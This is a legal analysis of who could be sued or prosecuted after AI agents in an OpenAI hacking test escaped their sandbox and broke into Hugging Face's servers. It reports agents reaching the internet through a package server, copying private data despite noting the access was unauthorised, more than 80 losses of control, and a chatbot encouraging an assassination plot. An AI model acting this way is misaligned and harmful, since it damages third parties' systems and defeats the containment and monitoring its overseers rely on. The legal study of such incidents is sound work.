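The closest precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging its doctors from referring patients to providers outside its network. The doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising its members. The California Supreme Court held that staff time diverted in this way can count as a loss of money or property. The time counts only if the organisation spent it protecting an existing mission from the practice it objects to, and if the work was independent of the lawsuit.

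LASST's mission seems to cover unsafe AI testing, and the court did not set a minimum number of hours. The independence requirement is harder to meet because LASST is a law group that brings cases, so OpenAI can argue that the briefings were preparation or publicity for this one. The briefings' dates and contents would help settle that. LASST's position also differs from the medical association's, because the association was helping members whom the policy affected directly, while LASST was telling people about an attack on another company.

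OpenAI also has a good policy argument. Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the UCL. Voters then required plaintiffs to have suffered a personal loss, partly to stop lawyers from suing without an injured client. That requirement would exclude very few advocacy groups if holding three briefings were enough. LASST probably has enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, but it could still lose on this point once OpenAI questions its staff about how they spent their time.

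Suing in state court helps LASST because California courts apply the UCL's own standing test rather than the federal one. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation in federal court cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and educating the public about something it opposes.

### Whether OpenAI acted "knowingly"

LASST also has to prove a violation of section 502 to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful. California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the relevant facts, so OpenAI need not have known that it was breaking the law, but somebody at the company must have known about the unauthorised access. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

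The group points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' safeguards and to give them tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI made those decisions deliberately, but they are better evidence that it took a risk than that it knew of a break-in. OpenAI says it did not connect the attack with its agents until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Section 1714.46 does not establish that OpenAI knew sooner.

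LASST could argue that OpenAI did not have to know which company its agents would attack. In late May, six weeks before the attack, some of its staff had seen agents using the internet without OpenAI's permission. But section 502 protects the owners of other computers, and an agent that reads a public web page may break OpenAI's rules without accessing anything the site's owner has closed off. LASST's case would be much stronger if it could show that staff knew before July about the attack on RubyGems in May. Wilful blindness is no easier to prove, because the federal test requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth.

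LASST also alleges unfairness, which does not require a violation of section 502. Lotz quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is unfair. This is probably the better claim on the facts, since OpenAI saved time and money on precautions while Hugging Face had to respond to the attack. But California courts disagree about how to define unfairness when the parties are not competitors, and a judge may be reluctant to use such a loose standard to decide how a company should test AI models.

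Even if LASST wins, the injunction may achieve little. LASST has asked the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The law already forbids that, and the order would not clearly cover an accidental escape like the one OpenAI describes. An order requiring isolated sandboxes or live monitoring would address the cause, but the judge would have to supervise technical precautions that may soon be out of date.

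### Public nuisance

The Attorney General avoids the problem of standing, and the public nuisance claim does not depend on section 502. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers health or interferes with the use of property for a considerable number of people. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets an authorised public body or officer have it abated (stopped or cleaned up).

*People v. ConAgra* (2017) is the main California authority on the knowledge this requires. Ten cities and counties took five companies to trial over lead paint in older homes, and the judge held three of them liable. The Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment because those three or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes with actual knowledge that it was hazardous. A judge could infer that knowledge from circumstantial evidence, but showing that the companies should have known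 was not enough. The three companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

That standard is stricter than negligence, but it requires knowledge of the hazard, not of the particular victim. The paint companies did not have to know which children would swallow the dust, so OpenAI need not have known that its agents would attack Hugging Face. The parties will probably disagree about what the hazard was. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI can hardly deny knowing that the models were capable of attacks, since it had published warnings about them. It can say that its leaders did not know the environment was flawed, and the early sightings by lower-level staff may not be enough to prove that they did.

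The state could also argue that *ConAgra* does not apply because the paint companies sold a product that other people put on their walls, while OpenAI ran the agents itself. California courts have sometimes held people liable for nuisances they carelessly created. If a court did so here, the state could win with much the same evidence as in a negligence case, without proving a loss that negligence law recognises. The gas leak is an encouraging example for the state. In 2018 the gas company agreed to pay $119.5 million to settle claims by the state and local governments, including claims for public nuisance, whereas local businesses recovered nothing in negligence for their lost earnings.

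The state must also show that the nuisance still exists. Lead paint was still on the walls when the court ordered its removal, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, and OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes. The Attorney General responds that OpenAI's testing is a continuing threat, citing more than 80 losses of control. The strength of that argument will depend on how many of them happened after OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes.

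The UCL caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how violations are counted. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and courts can count misleading statements separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, calculated by counting individual communications. OpenAI could therefore owe more for misleading statements to its customers than for its agents' actions against Hugging Face.

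### Hugging Face's decision

Hugging Face has a more direct claim than any of these plaintiffs, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. On the day OpenAI admitted its part, he said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). In an August interview, he compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people trust to run without checking every step, and attributed the attack to mistakes by engineers (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Such mistakes sound like negligence, the claim under which Hugging Face would find it hardest to recover its costs.

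He told CBS News that such attacks must remain illegal, that companies should be accountable for the agents they create, and that developers should have to disclose attacks by their agents. His company reported the intrusion to the authorities, which he said was mandatory.

Instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what its agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on cyber defence, TechSpot reports. Hugging Face could have obtained the agents' records in a lawsuit, but a court might have kept them from the public. A court would also have been very unlikely to award anything like $100 million for the cost of responding to the attack. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July. In August it let three outside investigators study some of the agents' transcripts, much less than Delangue had asked for.

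Delangue does not seem to have given a legal reason for not suing. Bot Mutiny reports that Whitmer told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. One may be that AI developers, including OpenAI, are its customers and publish models on its platform. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's security, and any weakness they found could reduce the damages. The economic loss rule and the hacking laws' intent and knowledge requirements are further obstacles, so the decision looks sensible even if Hugging Face believes that OpenAI was careless.

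Hugging Face still has time to change its mind and sue. The CFAA allows two years from the attack or the discovery of the damage, so the deadline under that law is probably July 2028. Section 502 allows three years. If evidence from the other suits showed that OpenAI's staff knew about the break-in while it was happening, Hugging Face's claims under both laws would be much stronger.

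## Can a developer or its staff be convicted of a crime?

To convict OpenAI under the hacking laws, a prosecutor would have to prove the same knowledge and intent that Hugging Face would have to prove in a lawsuit, but beyond reasonable doubt. On the public evidence, a hacking charge over the July attack would probably fail. If an agent's attack killed somebody, a prosecutor would have a better chance, because some homicide offences require only serious carelessness.

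### The federal hacking offences

Four offences in the CFAA could apply to a break-in by an AI agent. The elements in the table come from govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Offence | State of mind about the intrusion | State of mind about the harm | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C): obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | None required | 1 year, or 5 years in aggravated cases |
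| (a)(5)(A): sending harmful code | Knowingly sending a program or command | Intent to cause damage | 10 years with a listed harm; life if the offender recklessly causes a death |
| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(C): other damage | Intentional access without authorisation | None required, if damage and loss result | 1 year |

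The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, interference with a patient's care, and damage to ten or more computers. The Act applies to companies as well as people. A federal court can fine a convicted company up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The company also forfeits its property used in the crime, which for an AI developer might include expensive servers.

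For the Hugging Face attack, a prosecutor could easily prove that the agents entered servers without permission and copied private data. Damage is more doubtful, because the Act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. A prosecutor could avoid that problem by charging the first offence, which requires the intruder to obtain information but not to cause damage. Intent would be harder to prove, since three of the offences require intentional access and the fourth requires an intention to cause damage.

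The legal scholar Orin Kerr wrote in the *New York University Law Review* in 2003 that most laws of this kind require a person to know both that they are gaining access and that they lack authorisation. Anthropic's intrusions illustrate the difference, because the company meant its models to break into a target but thought the target was fictional. Nobody at the company is known to have realised at the time that it was real.

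### The Morris worm

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) is the best-known precedent for a program that did more harm than its author intended. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm to demonstrate the poor security of computer networks. He wanted it to spread without disrupting anyone's work, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy and usually didn't install another if it did. Because Morris worried that programmers would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, he had it install another one every seventh time a computer reported having one.

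Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Copies accumulated and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Dealing with the worm cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) still require intentional access.

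The case helps a prosecutor because it confirms that a person can access a computer by launching a program, without choosing that particular machine, and that misjudging the damage is no defence. But Morris designed his worm to enter computers on which he had no account, partly by guessing passwords, and misjudged how fast it would copy itself. OpenAI, by contrast, put its agents in a sandbox to keep them out of other people's computers, and was wrong about whether they would get in.

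The court also quoted a Senate report explaining that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Access that results from a badly run test fits that description fairly well.

### The theory of reckless testing

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a prosecutor could nevertheless use (a)(5)(B). They are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, an American firm that advises companies on the CFAA. On their theory, a developer may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it disables a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software and leaves it a restricted route to the internet.

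A jury might well accept that description of OpenAI's test, but it would not be enough for a conviction. Under (a)(5)(B), the defendant must intentionally access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly cause damage. So someone who recklessly releases a program that breaks into a server is not guilty unless he also intended the break-in.

Cohen and colleagues rely on *Morris* and on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a federal judge in Georgia found that a claimant had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. Porsche did not intend the damage its remote software update caused to a car, but it sent the update on purpose, just as Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers. Neither case allows recklessness to replace intentional access.

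OpenAI told its agents to hack, but the target was test software that it was entitled to attack, so it had no criminal intention that could transfer to Hugging Face. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI still intended a break-in and that hitting the wrong target should not excuse it, just as criminal law does not excuse a gunman who aims at one person and kills another. But that rule applies to the gunman because he meant to commit a crime against somebody.

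Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him saying that the company "would have to be at least reckless", which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, that is knowledge, not recklessness. Calo's explanation is still closer to what the CFAA requires than Ballard Spahr's theory is, because a person who is practically certain that his program will enter a stranger's computer can hardly claim the entry was unintentional.

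Calo also thinks that, now that several attacks have happened, it should not be hard to show that a developer could have anticipated one. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, goes further in Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. He thinks only the first developer whose agents carried out an attack can claim not to have known, and that a repeat would be "at a minimum knowing". This seems too strong, because a developer may know that its agents are capable of an attack without knowing that the next test will lead to one.

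Large numbers of tests make the distinction harder to draw. If, to use invented figures, each test had an independent one in ten chance of causing a break-in, a developer that ran one test would be taking a risk, perhaps a reckless one, while a developer that ran 50 could be more than 99 per cent sure of at least one break-in. Criminal law does not normally treat such statistical near-certainty as intent. For example, a construction company that puts up enough tall buildings can be almost sure that a worker will die, but it does not kill him intentionally. The comparison is less helpful to a developer that could cheaply make each test safer and chooses not to.

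Federal prosecutors also have reasons to hesitate. According to Johnson, under Justice Department policy they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says nobody at the company knew during the July attack that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

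The case would be much stronger if staff had discovered the break-in and left the agents running. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a civil lawsuit with similar facts. Amazon sued Perplexity because its AI browser, Comet, logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with their consent and shopped for them. Amazon alleged that Comet kept doing this after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. A federal judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and issued an injunction, which was on hold pending an appeal as of late July. The judge did not need to find that a person had directed each visit. But Perplexity knew its service was visiting Amazon, whereas OpenAI says it learned of its agents' visit to Hugging Face only afterwards.

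### How a company acquires a guilty mind

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' states of mind to it. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for paying illegal rebates to favoured customers. The Court held that a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

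The employee need not be senior, and may even be disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. His manager had told him not to do this, but the federal appeals court that covers California still upheld Hilton's conviction for breaking competition law. In this respect, a company's criminal fault is easier to prove than the malice that justifies punitive damages, because in California an officer, director or managing agent must have committed or approved the malice. If one OpenAI engineer had deliberately let agents into Hugging Face's servers to improve a test result, that could have been enough to convict OpenAI.

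No such engineer is publicly known. A prosecutor might therefore try to combine what several employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. It did not report 31 such withdrawals by a customer who each time presented several cheques for smaller amounts. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one understood the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank knew both.

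If a court combined what different OpenAI staff saw in May, June and July, it might find that the company knew its sandbox was unsafe. But this would not show that the company intended to enter Hugging Face, because none of the staff is known to have intended it. Some courts also refuse to combine employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington did not let the government prove a company's guilty knowledge by combining pieces of information from employees who individually knew of no wrongdoing.

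Alston & Bird suggests that wilful blindness (*Global-Tech*) may help against a company that deliberately avoids finding out how its agents accomplish their tasks. But the doctrine substitutes only for knowledge, so it is poorly suited to the CFAA's access offences, which require intent. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, partly because it feared that "knowingly" would catch people who stumbled into someone else's files. California's hacking law still requires the defendant to act "knowingly", so the doctrine could be more useful to a state prosecutor there.

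A more radical approach would treat the agents themselves as employees. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the autumn that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment containing a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". He is probably right. The agents were doing a hacking task for OpenAI and trying to score well on it, so they seem to have acted within the scope of a job and for the company's benefit. Some of them also wrote that the attack was unauthorised.

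*New York Central* attributes a human being's guilty mind to the company, but the law does not currently recognise a guilty mind in an AI agent. Just Security predicts that companies will become increasingly likely to face criminal liability for the acts of their AI systems. But imposing that liability under the present statutes would be a large step for a judge, because American courts traditionally read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

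### When executives are liable

Executives can be guilty if they personally order, help with or join in a crime. In a few fields they can also be guilty of a violation they took no part in, if they had the power to prevent it and did not. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, had received a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration and had left the problem to subordinates. He was convicted and fined $250. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority and responsibility to fix the problem and had not done so.

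The penalty can include prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, even though they had not known their eggs were contaminated.

The *Park* doctrine would suit the facts at OpenAI, where early warnings reached lower-level staff and may not have reached the leadership. But it depends on statutes, mainly food and drug laws, that allow a conviction without proof of a guilty mind. The CFAA's hacking offences require intent or knowledge, so neither an executive who runs a careless AI company nor an engineer who configures a sandbox badly is guilty of hacking under *Park*.

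### English hacking law

England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 treats recklessness much as the CFAA does. Under section 3, a person commits an offence if he does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will impair it. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage such as loss of life or disruption of essential services. It also requires knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and carries up to life imprisonment in the worst cases.

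Section 3 is easier for a prosecutor to use in one respect, because it expressly treats causing an act as doing it. A developer could not defend itself simply by saying that the agent did the hacking, but it could still argue that it did not know the agent was acting without authority on someone else's machine.

Section 3A goes further than American law by making it an offence to supply an "article", which includes a computer program, believing that it is likely to be used to commit or help with a computer crime. The supplier need not want the crime to happen. The maximum sentence is two years.

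The meaning of "likely" is unclear when a company has a million customers. A developer of a capable coding model can be sure that somebody will misuse it but believe that any particular customer probably won't. If the first belief were enough, the makers of ordinary security tools would be criminals too. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the supplier developed the article primarily for crime, and whether it is sold commercially and has widespread legitimate uses. A general-purpose model should easily pass that test, but a model might not if its developer trained it for hacking and published it without restrictions after seeing criminals take up an earlier version. A developer could also argue that customers who use a model through its website receive a service, not a program, but it could not argue this if it had published the weights.

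An English prosecutor would then have to attribute the belief to the company. Under the traditional rule, the belief must be held by somebody senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind", which is a much narrower test than the one in *New York Central*. Parliament has since extended the rule to senior managers for at least some offences, but an on-call engineer's knowledge would still not be enough.

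### Knowing that some users will commit crimes

Outside special offences such as section 3A, a developer does not usually become an accomplice by selling a tool that it knows some customers will misuse. The US Supreme Court explained why in two recent civil cases, where it drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to stop it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and that the companies had treated the group much as they treated everyone else.

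The court applied similar reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers kept selling, through distributors, to dealers they knew were supplying traffickers. The court, again unanimous, held that this was indifference, not assistance. A seller of ordinary goods does not join in every crime committed with them just because he knows that some buyers will be criminals.

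Without that limit, a hardware shop or a telephone company would regularly be an accomplice to its customers' crimes. The argument applies less easily to a developer, because a developer can shape what its model will help with. But failing to do so carefully enough is negligence, which is different from wanting a crime to succeed.

The prosecutions of FedEx and Backpage, which Just Security compares, help show when a company or its staff can be convicted over customers' crimes. Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubts about FedEx's intent. Backpage, a classified advertising website, did much more to help its criminal customers. Its staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past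 its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others.

A developer that offers everyone the same general-purpose model resembles FedEx, while one that helps a customer rephrase requests so that the model will attack a bank is closer to Backpage. The case is harder when a developer identifies a customer in the middle of an attack and keeps the account open because the customer pays well. The developer then knows about a specific crime and supplies what the criminal needs to continue, so a jury could more easily infer that it chose to help. Anthropic, by contrast, banned GTG-1002's accounts.

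English law also requires an accomplice to intend to assist or encourage the crime. Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was going to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise". Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence in 2021. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not address whether Replika was responsible.

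England has a separate offence that could apply more widely. Under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of doing something capable of assisting a crime if he believes that the crime will be committed and that his act will help, even if he does not want it to happen. Acting reasonably is a defence, and it would probably protect a developer with sensible filters. It would be less useful to a developer that kept serving a customer after identifying them as a hacker.

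### Florida's inquiry into OpenAI

Florida is testing these rules in a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the investigation in April 2026 over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six, according to Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*. The gunman had discussed the attack with ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Uthmeier: "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

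Uthmeier is relying on a Florida statute that makes anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as guilty as the person who commits it. Applying it to OpenAI raises the question of whether a chatbot's answers count as the company's own advice. Even if they do, a prosecutor would still have to show that someone at OpenAI had the necessary intent, because Florida's standard jury instruction requires an accomplice to have a conscious intent that the crime be done. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen.

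The state's subpoena seems designed to find out who that might be. It demands OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on cooperation with the police, including every change between March 2024 and April 2026. It also asks for organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff on three dates, the last of which is the day of the shooting. These documents could show that a manager knew about dangerous conversations and decided not to report them. That would be better evidence of carelessness than of complicity, so a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which Florida also recognises, may be more realistic. Even that offence requires a gross and flagrant disregard for human life.

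Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier was considering charges against OpenAI itself, but none appears to have followed by early December. Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that in September he asked legislators for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crime. The request suggests some doubt that existing law is enough, though he may simply want a clearer law.

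### Deaths caused by an attack

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's network, and a patient dies because doctors cannot see her scans. If nobody at the developer intended the intrusion, the hacking offences probably do not apply. But involuntary manslaughter in California does not require intentional access. It covers killing someone without malice through criminal negligence. The California Supreme Court defined criminal negligence in *People v. Penny* (1955) as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is incompatible with a proper regard for human life. To convict, a jury must find that the conduct created a high risk of death or serious injury and that a reasonable person would have known this, whether or not the defendant did.

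The law therefore treats similar carelessness very differently depending on the result. A developer may have no criminal liability if its escaped agent wipes the records of a thousand businesses, but disabling a single intensive care unit could lead to a conviction.

A company can be convicted of involuntary manslaughter. In 2018, a worn hook failed on an old power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, and no executive went to prison.

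PG&E's case helps a prosecutor, but a power company knows that a fire in dry country can kill people. A developer, too, would have to know facts that pointed to a danger to life. A record of agents reading public web pages or copying data would not be enough. The risk would be much more obvious if agents had disrupted hospitals or other essential services in earlier tests and the developer ran them again with the same weak barrier. The July attack was on a platform for AI models, and little in OpenAI's published records suggests that its tests carried a high risk of death.

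Prosecutors have rarely succeeded against the makers of dangerous technology. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fire, but a jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" against Uber, Just Security reports. They charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service and later pleaded guilty. The nearest equivalent in an AI test is an on-call engineer who sees an alert and lets the test continue. Prosecutors might be tempted to charge the engineer, even though the managers who designed the test may have had more influence over the danger.

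A homicide case can also fail because prosecutors cannot prove causation. In September 2020, ransomware disabled computers at Düsseldorf University Hospital in Germany, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city. The diversion delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. Prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but concluded that they could not prove the delay had caused her death, because she might have died anyway. A developer whose agent caused a similar delay would have the same defence.

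England has an offence better suited to a badly organised company. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. The way senior managers organised the activity must be a substantial element of the breach, but no individual manager has to be guilty. A decision by senior managers to run every hacking test without monitoring could meet this requirement, but one engineer's mistake could not. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

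### What prosecutors have done

About five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and other federal statutes against people who use AI to illegally break into or damage computers. The directive, in Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), specifically includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully.

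A developer that runs its own agents uses AI, so the executive order's wording could cover it, but only if the access is already illegal. The order may make an investigation more likely, but it doesn't make a conviction easier, because an executive order cannot remove an element from a crime that Congress has defined. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they write that developers may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

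Even an investigation may be unlikely at the federal level. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reported on 24 September that the FBI had not publicly announced one. FBI director Kash Patel had told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude OpenAI, based on what is known so far. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law.

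State officials have been more active, but mostly under civil law. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026). Florida has a criminal inquiry into OpenAI and a civil suit against it, filed on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September, Attorney General Uthmeier asked the court for immediate restrictions on ChatGPT in Florida. His reasons included the hacking of third parties' servers, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026).

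In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The department had approved the company's restructuring as a for-profit business a year earlier. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean prosecutors think a crime has occurred. No prosecutor appears to have charged a developer or any of its staff over an attack by an AI agent.

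## What evidence would show what the developer knew?

Punitive damages and most of the hacking offences depend on what particular people at a developer knew before an attack. The public record of the Hugging Face attack contains little evidence of this. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's August technical report, criticizes the report for including essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. A claimant or prosecutor would have to find that reasoning in internal records or get it from witnesses, and then persuade a judge to let the jury hear it.

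### The developer's published statements

A claimant can use a developer's system cards, safety frameworks and incident reports against it because they are the developer's own statements. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true, but they make an exception for a party's own statements when its opponent offers them.

A developer cannot use this exception to introduce its own statements. A claimant could read the jury the statement in OpenAI's technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But OpenAI could not simply read out its own statement that the leaders handling the 5 July incident had missed the significance of the agents' messages. Those leaders would normally have to testify, and the claimant's lawyer could then ask them what they had read that week.

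A system card is a statement by the company and not just one engineer, but it covers a particular model, usually with its safeguards on. A card for one of OpenAI's products is only indirect evidence about the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. A safety framework can prove that senior staff had considered a type of danger and decided how to respond, but not that they knew a particular sandbox was failing.

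Public criticism by a company's own researchers is usually less specific. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a suit over a ChatGPT user's mental-health crisis, quotes a warning by OpenAI safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and a reply by the chief executive, Sam Altman. The hearsay rule probably would not exclude the warning if the claimant used it only to show that Altman had received it, and his reply is evidence that he had. But a warning about company culture gives little notice that agents can escape through a package server.

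### Messages, tickets and approvals

The ticket or messages from 27 June could be the most useful documents in a case over the Hugging Face attack. They might show who investigated the alert, how serious they thought it was, and why they advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the responders linked "observed internal activity" to agents using Artifactory as a "network pivot", a machine that an intruder uses to reach others. It does not say whether the responders thought those other machines were inside or outside the company. Their decision would look like a misjudgment if they thought the agents could reach only OpenAI's own network, and much worse if they knew the agents could reach the internet.

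An internal message can prove notice even if its author was mistaken, because the claimant only has to show that somebody received the warning. Using the message to prove that an escape happened is harder in a California court than in a federal one. Federal Rule 801 treats an employee's statement about a matter within their job as the company's own. Section 1222 of California's Evidence Code requires the speaker to have had authority to make statements on the subject for the company, which usually means somebody fairly senior. An engineer's message that "the agents are out" might still qualify in California as a routine business record. The difference matters because all three pending suits against developers are in state court.

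OpenAI would object that a claimant can always find one alarmed message among thousands. Engineers exaggerate and joke, and many of the problems they warn about never happen. A jury would need to know how the recipients normally treated such messages and what they did about this one.

Approval records can show that a warning reached someone with authority over the test. A claimant would want to know who agreed to run ExploitGym without filters and who approved the restart on 7 July. A senior manager's name on either decision would help a claimant seeking punitive damages. The papers attached to the approval may matter more than the signature, because they can show what the manager was told. If a manager approved the restart after reading a two-line summary, the approval by itself would prove knowledge only of what was in the summary.

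### Should developers write everything down?

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it. When a test needs weaker safeguards, they recommend recording the risk assessment, the containment measures and the people who approved the decision. They think these records can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness.

A developer's written record can help or hurt its defense, depending on what it contains. Suppose a developer writes that agents may try to reach the internet through the package server, so staff have cut the connection and set a monitor to stop the test if they try. If the agents get out anyway, the record is good evidence of care. If the developer instead writes that fixing the same danger would delay the test by a week, and runs the test without the fix, the record proves that the company was aware of the risk,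 which is often the hardest part of recklessness to prove. It also names the people responsible.

The advice is sound for a developer that acts on its own assessments. Keeping no records would not protect a developer from a negligence claim, as Kmart's case shows, though it could make malice harder to prove.

If a company has its lawyers write the assessment and then uses their advice at trial to show that it took care, it generally has to let the other side see that advice.

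### Agent logs

A party offering a log must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence that it is what the party says it is. Under the federal rules, a qualified person can certify that a computer system produces accurate records. California courts presume that a printout accurately represents the information on the computer unless the other side produces evidence to the contrary. OpenAI would struggle to dispute the authenticity of logs from its own servers. English courts have long presumed that computers work properly, but that presumption has had a poor reputation since the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using figures from its faulty Horizon software.

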